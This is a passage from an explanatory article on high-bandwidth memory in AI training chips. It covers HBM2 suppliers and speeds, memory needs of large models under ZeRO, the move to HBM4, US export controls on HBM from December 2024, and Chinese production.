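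Training with 16-bit numbers was easier on Google's TPUs than on Nvidia's GPUs because TPUs used a new format, bfloat16, which has the same range as a 32-bit floating-point number but far less precision. The 16-bit format on Nvidia's GPUs has a narrower range, so programmers had to rescale some values during training to keep very small ones from becoming zero.

Links between chips mattered most for the largest jobs, because no increase in one chip's memory bandwidth could have matched the speedup from connecting hundreds of chips. Norrie and colleagues estimate that a single TPU v2 would have needed 60 to 400 days to train one of Google's production networks. Google therefore connected 256 chips in a TPU v2 system and 1,024 in a TPU v3 system. On the TPU v3 system, three of the six production programs reached 99% of a perfect 1,024-fold speedup, and a fourth reached 96%. The other two reached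 only 40% and 14% because they relied heavily on large lookup tables.

Jouppi lists the matrix units, the links and bfloat16 as the key features of the TPU design, but not HBM. The matrix units reduce the need for bandwidth because they use each fetched number more than 100 times. Norrie and colleagues, however, credit HBM, alongside bfloat16 and XLA, with keeping the arithmetic units supplied. The two accounts are compatible if the faster arithmetic required HBM2 but HBM2 was not the main source of the speedup.

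Two start-ups tried to do without DRAM by using only SRAM, the fast memory on the processor chip itself. Graphcore's GC2 had 300 MB of SRAM and a peak speed of 122 trillion operations per second, close to that of the V100 and TPU v3. Cerebras built a single processor from a whole silicon wafer. It had 18 GB of SRAM and drew 15 kilowatts. Both designs relied on small batches to save memory. As of February 2020, neither company had reported how long its hardware took to train a network to a given accuracy, so it was unclear whether these processors could match chips with HBM2.

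### When the model no longer fits

Capacity was a harder limit than bandwidth, because a program without enough memory may not run at all, rather than just run slowly. Wang and colleagues reached this limit with their largest networks. A V100 had 16 GB, and each TPU v2 core had to keep a full copy of the network in its own 8 GB. Only a CPU server, with 120 GB of much slower memory, could train the largest networks.

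Nvidia later offered the V100 with 32 GB, the most that four JESD235A stacks can hold. Nvidia's data sheet also lists the V100S, a faster version with the same 32 GB capacity and a peak bandwidth of 1,134 GB/s. That bandwidth requires 2.2 Gb/s per wire, above the 2 Gb/s of the 2016 standard.

To see how quickly a model fills 32 GB, consider what training stores for each weight. Large language models commonly use an update rule called Adam, which keeps two running averages per weight. They also use mixed precision, in which the chip does most of its calculation with 16-bit numbers but keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, because many updates are too small to register in 16 bits. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper by Rajbhandari and colleagues, counts 16 bytes per weight:

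| Stored for each weight | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight, 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradient (how the error changes with the weight), 16-bit | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight, 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages, 32-bit | 8 |
| Total | 16 |

*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count of 16 bytes per weight. At that rate, a 32 GB V100 can hold at most 2 billion weights and Graphcore's 300 MB can hold about 19 million, with no room left for layer outputs in either case.

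GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion weights. They take up only 3 GB in 16-bit form, but training needs at least 24 GB. The larger V100 had 32 GB, but *ZeRO* reports that the standard software of the time could not train GPT-2 on a single one, because layer outputs and other temporary data also needed space.

Later models needed far more memory than any single chip had. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) lists memory requirements of 128 GB for Megatron-LM and 284 GB for Turing-NLG, two large language models. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, training a model of that size would take 2.8 TB, or 88 V100s with 32 GB each, not counting the memory for layer outputs.

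In data parallelism, the usual way to train on several GPUs, each GPU works on a different part of the batch but keeps its own copy of all 16 bytes per weight, so 64 V100s could train no larger a model than one could. *ZeRO* describes a method that divides those bytes among the GPUs in three stages. The first divides the master copies and running averages, the second also divides the gradients, and the third also divides the 16-bit weights.

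With 64 GPUs, the third stage reduces storage on each GPU from 16 bytes per weight to 16 ÷ 64 = 0.25. *Zero redundancy distributed learning with differential privacy* (2023) lists 7.6, 14.4 and 128 billion weights as the largest models that 64 V100s could train with the first, second and third stages. These figures match the theoretical limits for 32 GB cards with nothing else in memory, so real models had to be smaller. The later stages also run more slowly. In the third, each GPU must fetch most of the weights from other GPUs during training, over links much slower than its own HBM2. Even the V100's NVLink connections had a combined peak of 300 GB/s, a third of its HBM2 bandwidth.

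## Who supplied HBM2, who else bought it, and what replaced it

Any memory maker could use JEDEC's standard, but until at least August 2017 only Samsung shipped HBM2 in volume. SK hynix, which had developed HBM with AMD and was the only maker of HBM1, was more than a year and a half behind.

### SK hynix's delay

*SK Hynix Adds HBM2 to Catalog* (Shilov, 2016) reports that SK hynix's August 2016 catalogue listed 4 GB stacks at 1.6 and 2.0 Gb/s per wire, both due that quarter. The dates then slipped several times. TweakTown's *AMD Vega to launch with slower HBM2, faster HBM2 later* describes a later version of the catalogue that listed both speeds for the fourth quarter. The next version moved the slower stack to early 2017 and gave no date for the faster one.

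*SK Hynix Advances Graphics DRAM* (Shilov, 2017) reports that by May 2017 SK Hynix had removed the faster stack from its catalogue, and that the slower one was due in the second quarter. In August the company was still preparing for volume production. It had caught up by December 2018, when its stacks ran at 2.4 Gb/s.

SK hynix gave no reason for dropping the faster part. Shilov guessed that such complex stacks were hard to make without too many defects and hard to keep cool at high speed. Samsung's figures make his guess more plausible. Samsung said in an announcement reproduced by TechPowerUp that its first 8 GB stack ran at only 1.6 Gb/s on the standard 1.2 volts and needed 1.35 volts to reach 2.0 Gb/s. The energy needed to switch a wire grows roughly with the square of the voltage, so the higher voltage raised the energy per bit by about 27% ((1.35 ÷ 1.2)² ≈ 1.27).

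If Samsung's 4 GB stacks behaved the same way, this helps explain why Nvidia ran the P100's memory at 1.43 Gb/s. Neither company could easily deliver the initially announced 2 Gb/s at the standard voltage.

The slower stacks were a particular problem for AMD, SK hynix's main HBM customer. AMD's next graphics chip, Vega, had two HBM2 stacks, while Fiji had four HBM1 stacks. At 1.6 Gb/s per pin, two HBM2 stacks supply 410 GB/s, less than Fiji's 512 GB/s.

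As of January 2016, Micron, the third large DRAM maker, had not said whether it would make HBM2. It sold GDDR5X, a faster version of GDDR5, and had its own stacked memory, the Hybrid Memory Cube, which it gave up in 2018. Micron did not enter the HBM2 market until 2020, so it offered no alternative to buyers of the first training chips.

### Which supplier for which chip

The evidence is clearest for Nvidia. Yole SystemPlus, a firm that takes chips apart to estimate their cost, identifies Samsung as the supplier of the P100's stacks in its teardown, *NVIDIA Tesla P100 Graphics Processing Unit (GPU) with HBM2*. Shilov (2017), in *Samsung Increases Production Volumes of 8 GB HBM2 Chips*, reports that Samsung's 4 GB stacks were also used in products with the V100's GPU, which agrees with Nvidia's own account of that chip.

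The only evidence of who supplied HBM for Google's TPUs is a statement by analysts. Patel, Cozma and Wong (2023) write in *Google AI Infrastructure Supremacy* that TPUs have used HBM from both Samsung and SK hynix since TPU v2, but they don't say which company supplied the memory for which chip. Google released TPU v2 in 2017, before SK hynix had reached volume production, so the first units probably used Samsung's memory.

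AMD may have had to change suppliers. Its Vega Frontier Edition card, launched in mid-2017, used eight-die stacks, and Samsung was the only company that had announced volume production of them. Shilov inferred that AMD was buying from Samsung but could not confirm it.

### Prices and demand

The best-known estimate of HBM2's price comes from an executive at SK hynix, which sold it. He or she said in 2017 that customers would pay at least double, and up to 2.5 times, what they had paid for HBM1 (Shilov, 2017, *SK Hynix*). Shilov doesn't make clear whether this meant the price per stack or per gigabyte. Because a four-die HBM2 stack held four times as much as an HBM1 stack, paying 2.5 times as much per stack would have cut the price per gigabyte by 37.5%, while paying 2.5 times as much per gigabyte would have made each stack ten times as expensive.

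Samsung said in July 2017 that it was increasing production of 8 GB stacks to meet rising demand, and it expected them to make up more than half of its HBM2 output by the first half of 2018. Nvidia's 32 GB V100 needed four 8 GB stacks. Shilov thought AMD's graphics cards, rather than training chips, would use the most HBM2. Nvidia and Google were therefore competing for memory with AMD, which used it in graphics cards for gamers.

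### What a common standard gave buyers

The JESD235A standard made a second supplier possible by fixing the number of wires, the commands and the pattern of solder bumps. A chip designer could then plan one interposer and one memory controller for stacks from different companies.

The HBM2 standard did not guarantee that a second supplier would be ready on time, or that all stacks would be equivalent. It allowed speeds of both 1.6 and 2.0 Gb/s, but a processor that needed 2.0 Gb/s could not use SK hynix's 2017 product. Each manufacturer also chose between legacy and pseudo-channel mode and set the temperature at which the emergency signal switched on.

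A buyer also had to test each supplier's stacks with its own processor, a process called qualification. This matters more for HBM than for ordinary memory modules because a bad stack can ruin the whole package, while a technician can replace a bad module. Qualification is still a separate step, and Micron describes sending customers production-ready samples of its HBM3E, a much later generation, for this purpose.

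Designing for HBM also took time. SK hynix said in 2015 that more than ten companies were working on chips with HBM, but by August 2016 only AMD and Nvidia had introduced any.

### Faster stacks and other buyers

In January 2018, Samsung began mass production of Aquabolt, an 8 GB stack that ran at 2.4 Gb/s per pin on the standard 1.2 volts. Its peak bandwidth was 307 GB/s, 50% more than the first version at the same voltage. Samsung said it had reduced the slight differences in arrival time between signals passing through a die's thousands of TSVs. It also added more solder bumps between the dies to carry heat out of the stack.

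In December 2018, JEDEC raised the speed limit in its HBM standard to 2.4 Gb/s with a revision called JESD235B. This changed little in practice because Samsung and SK hynix already sold stacks at that speed, according to Shilov (2018) in *JEDEC Updates HBM Spec to Boost Capacity & Performance*. The revision's main addition was a stack of twelve dies, which would hold 12 GB with the 8-gigabit dies of the time and 24 GB with future 16-gigabit ones. No company had announced a twelve-die stack, and JEDEC had not yet settled how tall one could be. The revision also added a new footprint for these larger stacks, according to Semiconductor Digest's *JEDEC updates groundbreaking high bandwidth memory standard*.

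By 2019, other makers of training chips were also buying HBM2. AMD released the Instinct MI60 in late 2018, and the Israeli start-up Habana Labs announced Gaudi in 2019. Each chip had 32 GB of HBM2 in four stacks, with a bandwidth of about 1 TB/s. Both matched the capacity of the largest V100 and had slightly more bandwidth than the standard V100, so HBM2 itself gave Nvidia and Google no lasting advantage.

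The table shows how HBM2 got faster in actual products. The data rates are calculated from each chip's peak bandwidth and number of stacks.

| Accelerator | Year | HBM2 stacks | Peak bandwidth | Data rate per pin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Tesla P100 | 2016 | 4 | 732 GB/s | 1.43 Gb/s |
| Nvidia Tesla V100 | 2017 | 4 | 900 GB/s | 1.76 Gb/s |
| AMD Instinct MI60 | 2018 | 4 | 1,024 GB/s | 2.00 Gb/s |
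| Nvidia V100S | 2019 | 4 | 1,134 GB/s | 2.21 Gb/s |
| Google TPU v4 | 2020 | 4 | 1,200 GB/s | 2.34 Gb/s |
| Nvidia A100, 40 GB | 2020 | 5 | 1,555 GB/s | 2.43 Gb/s |

None of these chips reached the 2 Gb/s of the January 2016 standard until almost three years after its publication. By 2020, accelerators ran HBM2 about 70% faster than the P100 had, over the same number of wires per stack.

### From HBM2 to HBM4

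TPU v4 and the first A100 were the last flagship training chips from Google and Nvidia to use HBM2. Google deployed TPU v4 in 2020, and *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chip ran 2.1 times as fast as TPU v3. Its memory bandwidth was only a third higher. Its two cores also shared 128 MiB of on-chip memory, which could reduce how often they accessed HBM.

In late 2020, within months of launching the A100 with HBM2, Nvidia announced an 80 GB version with HBM2E, an extension of HBM2 that JEDEC had specified at up to 3.2 Gb/s. The new memory raised the bandwidth to about 2,000 GB/s with the same GPU. Nvidia used HBM3 in the H100 in 2022, and Google's Ironwood, announced in 2025, uses HBM3E.

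Micron's twelve-die HBM3E stack holds 36 GB and supplies more than 1.2 TB/s. One stack therefore has slightly more capacity than TPU v4's four stacks combined, and at least as much bandwidth.

HBM4, standardized in April 2025, doubles the number of data wires to 2,048, the first increase since HBM1. At 8 Gb/s per wire, the peak bandwidth is 2 TB/s per stack, according to James, eight times that of HBM2 in 2016. A stack of sixteen 32-gigabit dies holds 64 GB, also eight times as much. Nvidia chose HBM4 for Rubin, its GPU generation planned for 2026.

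### The US export rule of December 2024

In December 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales of HBM to China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo through its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). HBM2 was well behind the leading edge by then, but it was still fast enough to be covered. The bureau argued that China's AI chips depended on imported HBM, so restricting it would slow Chinese efforts to produce them.

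The rule covers any HBM with a bandwidth above 2 GB/s per square millimetre of stack or package. The bureau chose bandwidth per unit area, rather than bandwidth alone, because chip designers could otherwise get around the limit by using more, smaller stacks. The bureau said that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

A separate provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, allows some sales without an individual licence if the memory stays below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. With SK hynix's footprint of 91.99 mm², HBM2 falls on both sides of that line:

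- At 1.6 Gb/s, a stack supplies 2.2 GB/s per square millimetre. The rule covers it, but it can qualify for the exception.
- At 2.0 Gb/s, the figure is 2.8, and the same applies.
- At 2.4 Gb/s, the figure is 3.34, just too high for the exception.

The last result depends on the footprint, because a stack only 2% larger would fall below the limit. HBM1, at 3.2 GB/s per square millimetre, would come closer to the upper limit than the HBM2 of 2016, even with half the bandwidth per stack. Bandwidth per square millimetre is therefore a poor guide to which generation is more useful in a training chip.

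The exception applies only if the seller has its headquarters in the United States or a listed allied country and has no parent company in China. The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly, and the seller must ship it straight to the packaging site. If that site belongs to a company from outside the United States and the listed allied countries, the finished chips must go back to the seller, which counts the stacks in them. A discrepancy of more than 1% halts further shipments until the seller resolves it.

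The finished chip must also stay below separate limits on processing power. These are based on a score, which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each input. The V100 scores 125 × 16 = 2,000. A data-centre chip with this score exceeds the limits only if it scores at least 3.2 per square millimetre, and the V100, at 815 mm², scores about 2.5. So in principle, a Chinese designer that was not under other sanctions could still import HBM2 for a chip comparable to Nvidia's best of 2017.

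Chinese companies also had time to prepare. The rule took effect on 2 December, but exporters did not have to comply with its HBM controls until 31 December. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) cites reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies acquired 7 million Samsung stacks that month, after 6 million earlier in the year. Because the HBM controls don't apply to memory already packaged with a processor, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung's stacks loosely to simple chips so that buyers in China could remove them.

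### Chinese production

China's largest DRAM maker, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), was making HBM2 by February 2026, according to Grunewald and Akula, about ten years after Samsung started. At that time Samsung, SK hynix and Micron produced 97% of the world's HBM, measured in wafers. It is unclear whether any of the three still makes HBM2 alongside its newer products.

CXMT's production seems to have remained small. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. Huawei was shipping its own HBM but had not named the manufacturer. Grunewald and Akula had estimated that Chinese companies would produce about 7 million HBM dies in 2026, mostly for HBM3, but that estimate now looks too high.

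CXMT is nevertheless moving to newer generations. In October 2026, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the plans, that the company planned to start making HBM3E even though as few as 20% of its chips were usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, gives a range of 20 to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. At those rates, even if both companies spent the same on each chip they made, each working chip would cost CXMT 2.3 to 3.5 times as much as it would cost SK hynix.
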